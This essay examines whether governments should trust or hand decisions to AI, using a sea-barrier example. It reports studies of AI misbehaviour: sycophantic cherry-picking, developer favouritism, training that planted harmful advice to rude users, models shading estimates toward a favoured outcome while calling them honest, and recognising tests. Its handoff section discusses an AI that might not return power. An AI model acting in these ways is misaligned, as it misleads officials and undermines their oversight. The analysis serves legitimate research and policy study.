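The ministry should also ask the AI both whether to approve the barrier and whether to cancel it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that four older models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas. If the AI recommends against both approval and cancellation, it is probably responding to the wording.

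The 10-point limit is a judgement, and the right figure depends on how close the decision is. If the government will reject any version that most fishing families oppose, and the AI predicts 58% support, an error of nine points would reverse the result. The ministry should survey real people about every version with predicted support that close to 50%.

A passing result applies only to the model tested. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 within months of Strimling's first study, and GPT-5 had a larger average error, 0.81 points compared with 0.68 for GPT-4.5. A ministry that switches models should run the test again.

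The people who will live behind the barrier in 100 years can't be surveyed, so there is no pass mark for the AI's predictions of what they will want. The ministry can ask the AI for several different accounts of what they might want and check whether the same version of the barrier would suit most of those accounts, but it should not treat any of them as those people's vote.

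## Checking whether the advice is trustworthy

An AI that forecasts well and has accurate information about what residents value can still give the minister bad advice about the sea barrier. It may recommend whatever she already wants, protect the company that developed it, pursue an aim nobody intended, or repeat a mistake that every other ministry's AI is also making. A good forecasting record doesn't rule out these problems, because questions in forecasting contests rarely give an AI a reason to favour one answer over another.

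### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy comes largely from training, because developers adjust a model using ratings that can reward an agreeable answer over a correct one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises research showing that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

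An AI can mislead this way without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses an assistant that chooses examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of sampling them fairly. Suppose the minister thinks the share of sea barriers that pay for themselves is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. Each success in a random sample would double the odds of the higher figure, so five successes in a row would take her from 50% to 97%. But an AI that picks only successes would show her five whichever figure is right, so she should stay at 50%. She would learn more by asking for a list of every large barrier finished between two dates, including the failures.

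*The Chancellor Trap* suggests that an AI may be sycophantic if its answers depend more on the wording of the question than on the facts. The minister can measure both effects. Suppose the AI raises its flood estimate by 0.1 when she hints that she wants the barrier, but lowers it by only 0.02 when she removes the doubtful 1911 tide reading, which ought to lower it by 0.2. The AI is then responding more to her hint than to the evidence. This test will miss a bias that stays the same whatever she hints.

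Sycophantic advice may do less harm than most experts expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart. The conversations probably helped because even a flattering AI mentioned things people had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to flatter more, the benefit shrank.

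This is good evidence against the fear that any sycophantic adviser makes people more extreme. But the participants were new to the problems, whereas a minister may have staked her career on the barrier. The conversations also made people more confident on tasks with no correct answer, so nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Tilts from developers and training text

AI companies have an interest in how their models discuss them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies by asking them to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed bad news about that company than bad news about the others, adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was overall. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean a model was entirely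 favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest.

| Developer | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | None detected |

Most of these effects are too small to notice in a single answer. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the tilt, caused it by accident or played no direct part in it. Among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least. They might be fairer, or they might be better at recognising a test.

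Numerical estimates can also be biased. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely an AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user named OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. A ministry choosing software to run the barrier's gates could swap the suppliers' names in the same way to see whether the assessment changes.

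Swapping names won't reveal a bias towards AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when recommending what to study or invest in. If an AI recommends AI-run flood warnings over a barrier, officials could ask again, describing the warning system without mentioning AI.

Training text can change how much weight a model gives to future generations. In *Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 paper, researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today, and incidental details, such as a sweatshirt, linked that character to a university. In one set of stories, characters who argued for future generations were linked to elite universities, and those who argued for people alive today were linked to less prestigious ones. A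 second set reversed this, and a third assigned universities at random.

| Extra training | Future-focused answers to open questions | Choices of a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite universities for the future's defenders | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite universities for the present's defenders | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Stories linking concern for future generations to elite universities doubled the share of future-focused answers, though a detail like a Yale sweatshirt is no reason to hold that view. The charity results are stranger, because even stories with randomly assigned universities raised the share of future-focused choices from 16% to 69%. The researchers designed the stories to test for such effects, and GPT-4.1 is an older model, so ordinary training may not influence current systems this much. Still,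 a minister who asks an AI how much people in the next century should count can't assume that its answer comes from moral argument. She should ask open questions as well as forcing a choice. Consistent answers would show that the AI's view is stable, but that view could still come from an irrelevant association with elite universities.

### Aims that nobody intended

Developers reward the behaviour they can observe, and a model may learn an aim that produces this behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Tests could easily miss this, as another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones, so a ministry that tested it only with polite users would have missed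 the problem.

More testing helps only if it covers the right conditions. If 300 independent tests find no failures, a ministry can be about 95% confident that the AI fails on fewer than 1% of questions like those tested. The ministry still knows little about how the AI behaves in untested situations.

Biased advice can also be harder to notice than a model exceeding its permissions, which can show up in computer logs. A biased flood estimate may look like a reasonable number.

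A good aim can bias an AI's estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They then swapped the sides and found that most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side funded the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while its summarised reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest. Anthropic's published tests had found recent Claude models largely honest, so standard testing had missed this problem. The biases were often small, though, and none of the tasks involved a real high-stakes decision.

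An AI that cares about future people might likewise raise its estimate of the probability of a flood from 0.7 to 0.8 to get the barrier built. The minister may share that concern, but her discount rate already accounts for it, so using the raised estimate would count future people twice. To test for this, officials can ask for the probability without mentioning the barrier, then ask again in a scenario where a high estimate would lead to something the AI seems to dislike, such as clearing a fishing village. The estimate should be the same both times.

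### Many offices, one error

An AI can be the best adviser for each office and still be a risky choice if every office uses it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that decision-makers who share a scoring rule can fail together. Suppose 20 coastal towns each need to decide how high to build a sea wall. An AI has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the sea level, while each town's own engineer has a 15% chance, independent of the others. Each town does better with the AI, but if they all use it, there is a 10% chance that all 20 walls will be too low. With separate engineers, the chance that at least half are too low is about one in 4,000. A national rescue fund could cope with three flooded towns much more easily than with 20.

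The usual remedy is a second opinion, but a second copy of the same model adds little. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 among copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

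Using different companies' models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because forecasters' errors can match even when their forecasts are right. Two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens. The study also used old models that worked from short descriptions of the questions, so current systems that search different sources may differ more.

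Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less inclined to copy an AI than busy officials are.

Before buying a second system to check the first, a ministry can test both on factual questions with known answers. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15% of yes-or-no questions instead, the second system disagrees with only a quarter of the first one's mistakes. This test can't reveal mistakes the two share on questions nobody has answered yet, which include most questions about the next century.

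### When the AI convinces everyone

Arguing with the AI and losing is a much weaker check on its advice than officials may feel it is, because AI can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) describes an experiment in which people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test with a possible donation of £1, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7.

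AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were very poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false.

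The fact that an AI convinced someone is evidence that it is right only if it is more convincing when it is right:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance it convinces when right ÷ chance it convinces when wrong)

Suppose officials initially think there is a 50% chance that a piece of advice is right. If a clumsy adviser convinces them 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise their estimate to 75%. If a brilliant adviser convinces them 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise their estimate to only 51%. The brilliant adviser may well be right more often, but officials would have to learn that from its record, because being convinced by it is almost no evidence that it is right.

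The researchers had told the AI to persuade, which a ministry would not do, and the participants were online volunteers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would help a minister who waited before deciding, but not one who signed the construction contract that week.

Officials can ask the AI for a short written case and check a random sample of its claims. If seven of 37 claims are false, checking ten will find at least one false claim about 91% of the time. But checking claims won't reveal an important fact that the AI left out.

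### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems show users a step-by-step account of their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that this display invites deference. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look as if it thinks, and so like something a person could defer to. On their account, people defer when they also believe that the system knows better than they do. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment, and it does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference.

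The medical studies it cites give the argument some support. Explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice but did not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants assumed that the model knew something they didn't. In experiments on skin diagnosis, explanations made lay people rely on AI too much, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A minister reading an AI's reasoning about storm surges is more like the lay people, so a coastal engineer should read it first.

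Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking AI for its reasons at all, which goes too far for public policy because officials can check many reasons without trusting the AI. For example, they can look up a tide record it cites. Displayed reasoning can also expose a bias. In the giraffe test, Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly about aiming for the good cause. But the Claude models often described a biased estimate as honest in their reasoning, so reasoning that looks clean is only weak evidence that the answer is unbiased.

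### Auditing advice about the distant future

A weather service can check this morning's forecast tonight. If an AI wrongly advises that a lower flood barrier will do, the ministry may find out 80 years later, after the developer has retired the model. By then nobody can retrain it or withdraw its other advice, and its successors may have inherited the mistake. Developers also can't train a model on floods that haven't happened. They can train it on people's ratings of its advice, but this rewards advice that sounds good now.

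A flood in 2106 might result from poor maintenance or a later government's cost-cutting, so it would not prove that the advice was bad. To judge the advice fairly, an auditor would need the exact question, the data the AI received, its full answer with probabilities, the options it rejected and the model version. The ministry should also record what officials changed before they acted. If the developer keeps a working copy of the model, investigators can later repeat the tests with swapped names and stakes.

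The record is useful long before 2106. Whenever the ministry adopts a new model, it can give that model the old file and ask for new advice. Because the evidence is the same, any change in the recommendation comes from the model or from chance variation in its answers, and officials should find out which before they alter the barrier. However, the comparison doesn't show which model is right.

### The case for optimism

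Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trusted AI advisers could help governments respond together to catastrophic risks. The advisers would need reliable ways of finding the truth, and enough common ground for people to trust the reasoning of one another's advisers. Each government would then hear about any real danger and know that the others were hearing the same. Goldhaber's main example is a runaway acceleration in AI, where AI companies have an obvious interest in reassuring advice. He lists flattery, developer bias and the difficulty of validating advice among his doubts, and expects many groups to call their AI truthful whether or not it is.

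Some of the evidence supports his optimism. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, and participants in their experiment found the more flattering AI less useful. Betley and colleagues found large differences between models, which suggests that some kinds of training may reduce hidden bias. But if advisers are so similar that they make the same mistakes, governments could coordinate around an error. Governments could instead agree on how advisers should cite evidence and report uncertainty, while using different models and data.

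The optimistic case depends on developers building advisers for accuracy and on other people checking the results. Each safeguard has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Building and scoring advisers for accuracy | Errors on questions with known answers | Bad judgement where no answer is known |
| Records of past advice | Repeated errors in one direction, and unexplained changes between versions | Errors whose effects have yet to appear |
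| Comparing independent systems | Faults that only one of them has | Errors they all share |
| Outside testing with swapped wording, names and stakes | Biases that depend on what the testers swap | Biases that never vary, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test |

Models sometimes recognise tests. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models said they might be in a test, typically because a news story was too recent for them to know about. Outside testers can reduce the problem by using real questions from the ministry's files.

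Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests setting up an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. Its findings would be more convincing if the companies it assessed did not fund it or choose its questions.

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden argues for starting early, because institutions take a long time to earn trust and people who have relied on bad methods may lose the judgement to replace them. A ministry that expects to rely on an AI in ten years should therefore start recording the AI's advice now, while it still has engineers who can work out for themselves how high a sea wall should be.

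## Who has the right to decide

Even if the AI has passed every check so far, whether it should decide on the sea barrier is a question of legitimacy, which accuracy alone may not answer.

### The case for handing off

The fullest recent argument for letting AI decide comes from Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The blogger first argues that AI could become much more virtuous than any person, because developers can try to make it honest and compassionate, whereas human evolution was not directed at morality. Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI systems are already friendlier and more reflective than people. This is weak evidence of virtue, since it could be sycophancy.

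AI could also become more competent at hard decisions, such as how to guard against new weapons or divide up resources in space, and it could decide quickly enough to keep up if technology starts changing very fast. Speed matters less for a sea barrier, which a government can spend years discussing.

Another argument comes from past moral error. Nearly every earlier society did things we now find appalling, such as oppressing people for their race or torturing prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be making such an error by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. We may later do the same to *digital minds*, conscious beings that run on computers. On this view, good advice from AI isn't enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice that seems strange or demanding. For example, people who conclude that eating meat is wrong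 rarely stop eating it.

An AI that keeps reflecting on morality could end up with values alien to ours. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will also drift a long way over the centuries unless somebody freezes them, and that freezing them would be worse, like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If values will change anyway, careful reasoning is a better guide than whichever values happen to spread fastest. But people can also change their values by arguing with each other and living with the results, as the Dutch did over the Eastern Scheldt. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this will improve human decisions enough in time, which may be right for decisions about the future of the galaxy but is much less obvious for decisions about a coastline.

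The AIs should pursue moral truths if there are any, and otherwise find a compromise between the moral views that people would hold after careful reflection. The size of the claimed benefit depends on two guesses that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without a handoff would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses imply that a future without a handoff would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible one.

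Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend handing off to today's systems. An AI would first have to meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave or from studying its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | The AI looks for moral truths, sometimes disagrees with people, and changes its mind in response to evidence |
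| No lock-in | It stays willing to revise its values |
| Coherence | Its preferences stay stable unless it finds a good reason to change them |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions it makes, and far more than people have before it makes most of them |
| Testing | A record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with it |

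Current models fail the coherence condition, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts. The conditions on alignment and lock-in also conflict. Testers can establish at most that an AI's aims are good when they test it, but the lock-in condition requires the AI to stay free to change those aims. If it changed its view of the marsh ten years after the handoff, it would be acting on values nobody had tested. Philosophical aptitude is hard to check too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but a persuasive AI might convince them even when it is wrong.

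### A duty to use better methods

A more modest argument starts from what politicians owe the public. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan proposed a *competence principle*, under which a government is presumed to act unjustly if its incompetent decisions deprive people of life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects. If that is right, a minister who knows of a provably better way to decide seems obliged to use it. Some supporters of AI in government conclude that politicians will have to use AI once it is both accurate and ethical.

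The duty to use provably better methods is convincing, but it doesn't require a minister to hand her decisions over to an AI. She can fulfil it by consulting the AI and taking its answer seriously, while still making the decision herself. Nor can anyone yet prove that an AI's methods are better for decisions whose outcomes are a century away, so the duty doesn't yet apply to them.

### Expertise and authority

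Estlund calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to infer that someone has authority because they know best. A doctor's expertise is a good reason to accept her advice, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

Estlund proposes that the justification for political power must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights carries no weight. But an atheist can fairly object to a law that rests only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this test to giving economists or graduates more power. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, and for Estlund that is enough to defeat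 the groups' claim to more power.

Estlund does think accuracy matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with a coin toss, which is just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. When a jury wrongly convicts someone, the jailer still has no right to release the prisoner, because a careful trial tends to reach the right verdict. The jailer would have little reason to respect a verdict reached by drawing lots. Democracy must likewise do better than chance, but it only has to be the most accurate of the methods acceptable to all qualified points of view, not the most accurate method available.

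Critics reply that this test would rule out more than rule by experts. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities also boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answered on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to rule by experts would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system.

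The best defence of Estlund is that under majority rule nobody has to accept that some citizens know better than others, whereas under rule by economists they do. Citizens could object to rule by an AI in the same way. Giving it power ranks no citizen above another, but a company has to build and update it, and citizens may doubt the company's judgement.

Brennan answers differently, arguing that incompetent people are not entitled to hold power over others, as Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He doesn't claim that experts are entitled to power. In the sea barrier case, his argument could be a reason to remove an incompetent minister, but it doesn't determine who should replace her. A better minister would solve the problem, and the same minister with good advice might too.

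Obeying an expert is also pointless if identifying the right one is as hard as answering the question. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens often have no reason to obey experts, or have reason to obey different ones. AI has an advantage because a public record of its forecasts could convince people with very different politics. Such a record makes it easier to justify giving an AI authority over a narrow factual question, such as how high the water will rise tonight, but no such record can show that the AI is right about what the marsh is worth.

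### Algorithms that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher fears that people could gradually come to depend on algorithms for public decisions, through a series of steps that each seemed sensible rather than a sudden AI takeover. He uses *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms organise how people make decisions and limit what they can do. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This reduces waste, but workers can't find anything unless the software plans their route.

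He argues that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. People must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a system's results, even if they know the results are good. If residents know only that an AI weighs the barrier's costs against its benefits, they can't object to its discount rate or to its use of the 1911 tide reading.

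A government could require systems that people can understand, but Danaher expects this to be difficult. Companies protect their methods as trade secrets, and it is often unclear why a system that learns from data gave a particular answer. Several algorithms may also interact in ways that no single person follows. Human review is a partial solution, because if only a few specialists understand the system, everyone else has to trust them and is in effect ruled by them.

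Even without AI, few voters understand the engineering advice behind a sea wall. Danaher accepts this, but he sees it as a compromise that we should improve on if we can, and AI could widen the gap in understanding. Unlike the systems he had in mind, language models can explain a decision in plain words, though a clear explanation may still leave out what actually influenced the answer.

Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom overstretched officials would miss and, with careful design, might be less prejudiced than people. He would weigh these benefits against the loss of understanding and participation.

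Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of what rulers owe the public, but is not wrong in itself. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. This may be true of the algorithm, but it doesn't excuse the officials who install it. A minister who owes residents an explanation still owes them one after she gives the decision to a system that can't provide it.

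### The worth of self-government

Some people value self-government even when it leads to worse decisions. Jakobson, in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, describes democracy as people's right to decide what kind of society they want, although their decisions are often slow, contradictory or irrational. Donahue similarly argues that a people needs its own record of moral achievement. Suppose two countries build identical flood barriers, one after years of argument and a vote, the other because an AI ordered it. Both are equally safe, but people in the first country can take credit for protecting their descendants and have practice in settling disputes.

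Bentham's Bulldog suggests that voting may be valuable only because of the decisions it produces. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. But almost everyone agrees on what a cancer treatment is for, while the argument about the marsh is partly about what the barrier should achieve.

Self-government can't outweigh everything, though. If the AI's plan would save 50,000 people who would drown under parliament's plan, it would be hard to tell them that their vote mattered more. But such cases rarely require handing the decision to the AI. If its advantage is a more accurate flood forecast, parliament can use the forecast and still make the decision. Self-government conflicts with saving lives only when people hear good advice and reject it.

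### Representatives, digital minds and the unborn

A defender of handoff can point out that most people already let others decide for them. Bentham's Bulldog calls representative democracy a form of handoff, and notes that few people object to keeping children from voting. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, and children get the vote when they grow up, so these examples support giving an AI temporary power better than permanent power.

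People born in 2090 have no vote on the barrier whether parliament or an AI decides. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that an election gives the consent of everyone affected. But under self-government those people will be able to raise the barrier, open its gates or demolish it, while under a permanent handoff they could do so only if the AI agreed.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects nearly all future conscious beings to be digital minds, and argues that human rule would exclude them. One proposed form of handoff is to give them political rights, after which they could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. If such minds exist and can suffer, they have a strong claim to be counted. That claim comes from having interests, not from forecasting well, so an accurate AI with no experiences would not have it.

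The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most of the value at stake is supposedly in distant space, so humans would give up little that they care about. They would still decide policies such as sea barriers and pensions. The argument's largest numbers concern galaxies full of digital minds, so they don't justify letting an AI make those policy decisions on Earth.

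### Whether people could take power back

The usual worry about handing power to AI is lock-in, meaning that nobody could undo it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the same worry would count against leaving power with humans, who have also kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious that starting with human rule is safer than starting with AI rule if power could later change hands in either case.

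Humans also make irreversible choices. If a minister lets a barrier destroy a marsh, later governments may be unable to restore it. But a government that keeps power this year can still hand it to an AI next year. Once it does, it can recover that power only if the AI gives it back or people can force the AI to.

An invented example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of governing well, producing 10 more units of benefit a year than human rule, and a 10% chance of governing badly, doing 50 units of harm a year. After ten years, everyone will know whether it governs well or badly, whether they test it as an adviser or let it govern. The table gives totals over a century, compared with human rule throughout.

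| Choice | If the AI is good | If the AI is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off now, permanently | +1,000 | −5,000 | +400 |
| Hand off now, with certain recall after ten years | +1,000 | −500 | +850 |
| Test for ten years, then hand off if the AI is good | +900 | 0 | +810 |

Handing power to AI now is best if people can certainly take it back, but waiting is better if the chance of recovering it from a bad AI is below about 91%. The example favours waiting by assuming that ten years of advice would reveal a bad AI, and that people would then hand power to a good one. If the chance that people would hand power to a good AI was below about 49%, even a permanent handover now would have a better average outcome. This is the strongest version of Bentham's Bulldog's argument, because Bentham's Bulldog expects people to resist exactly the moral conclusions that matter most. But this version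 depends heavily on how bad a bad AI would be.

People sometimes take power back from those who know more. A parliament that lets an independent central bank set interest rates can change the law if it dislikes the results. The bank doesn't control the courts or the police, outside economists can judge its work, and serious mistakes usually show within a few years. An AI's mistake about sea defences might stay hidden for decades, and by then the ministry relying on it might have no engineers able to take over.

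Bentham's Bulldog says an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Other parts of the proposal make it doubtful that humans could reverse it. A full handoff would eventually give AIs control of the legal system, so AIs would rule on whether taking power back was lawful. If digital minds had the vote, they could outnumber the humans who wanted power back, and overruling them would be the kind of disenfranchisement the essay condemns. Bentham's Bulldog also rejects a human veto, arguing that the AI would usually be right when the two disagreed, and the same reasoning would count against reversing the handoff.

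The proposal therefore relies heavily on the AI being willing to give power back. Bentham's Bulldog reports that current models seem more worried about lock-in than most people are, and proposes training them to worry about it more. This could help, but it offers little protection if the AI's values have changed for the worse, which is the case people fear.

Whoever controls the AI might also refuse to give power back. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring AIs from several leading companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion, to prevent a company or government from using a handoff to seize power. This would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but it would do less to catch an error that all the models share.

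A government could reduce the risk by giving an AI authority that expires after, say, five years unless parliament renews it, so that no one has to act to end the arrangement. The AI might still persuade parliament to renew it, and the expiry date would mean little if the AI controlled the courts and the police. Those institutions stay under human control if the AI operates only the barrier's gates, but they may not if it makes most high-stakes decisions.

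### What surveys say

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes an IE University poll in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians. YouGov and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public views on AI, have since asked more detailed survey questions.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
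| IE University | 2,500 adults in seven European countries, January 2019 | Would they prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians? | A quarter would |
| YouGov | 1,287 US adults, December 2025, weighted to represent the adult population | What would they not trust AI to do, even in principle? | 63% named political decisions |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |
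| Same survey | Same | Could AI make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
| Same survey | Same | How would they most like community decisions handled? | 49.7% wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided, and 3.7% wanted AI to decide for them |

Many people seem to separate expertise from authority, as Estlund does. In the survey, at most about a tenth of those who thought AI would make better decisions than their representatives wanted it to decide community matters. Few respondents wanted rule by politicians either, since only 8.4% wanted a human to decide community matters for them. Most apparently wanted to decide for themselves, which is practical for local matters such as a village hall but not for every clause of a pension law.

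The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its respondents online, and 67% of them were under 35. It warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. YouGov's sample represents American adults better, but YouGov didn't ask people to assume that the AI was more accurate, so its results can't distinguish people who doubt AI's ability from people who would object to its authority anyway.

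The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The organisation's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions than local representatives. These are different questions, and the later survey found only 36.6% agreement with a claim much like the second. The organisation may have described one result in two ways, so officials should see the original question before relying on the 58% figure. The index also found that 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies behind them, which matters because handing policy decisions to AI would involve both.

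Wording makes a difference in other surveys too. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to politicians using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to it. Even assistance doesn't always get support. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, only 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions. A ministry considering an AI for its flood gates should therefore ask about the actual arrangement, including who can overrule the AI, instead of about AI in general.

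Surveys can show that many ordinary people reject AI rule even when asked to assume that it is more accurate, and a government would need a good reason to dismiss them all as unreasonable. Under Estlund's test, even a minority's reasonable objection can count against a claim to authority. But opinion can't settle whether the AI is more accurate, or whether accuracy gives anyone a right to rule. As noted in the argument from past moral error, majorities have been wrong about both facts and justice.

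Public opinion could change. If 80% of voters asked an AI to run coastal policy, that would be a strong reason to let it, as long as later voters could withdraw the power. It would be a much weaker reason if nobody could end the arrangement, because the people living on the coast in 2126 would not have voted on it.

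## How much weight to give the AI's answer

A minister who keeps the right to decide still has to choose what to believe when the AI's forecast differs from her officials'. In the sea barrier case, the AI's estimate of the chance of a flood is 0.8 and the officials' is 0.6. Philosophers disagree about whether she should adopt the better forecaster's figure or weigh it with everything else she knows.

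### Replacing one's own reasons

On one view, a reliable authority's answer *pre-empts* a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them. A patient who accepts a specialist's diagnosis doesn't average it with her own guess. Lange traces the main support for this view, the *track-record argument*, to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If someone reliably outperforms you on a subject, you will be right most often if you believe them, and mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate.

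Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the minister answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the AI will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 80% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 75% of the time.

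The argument is convincing for yes-or-no answers when she can't tell which disagreements she would win. It is weaker for numerical estimates, because averaging can cancel errors. Suppose the AI's sea-level forecasts typically miss by 10 centimetres and the officials' by 20, in unrelated directions. An average that gives the AI four-fifths of the weight typically misses by about 9 centimetres, so the worse forecast has improved the better one. If neither side is biased, the officials' forecast deserves some weight as long as

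correlation between the errors < AI's typical error ÷ officials' typical error

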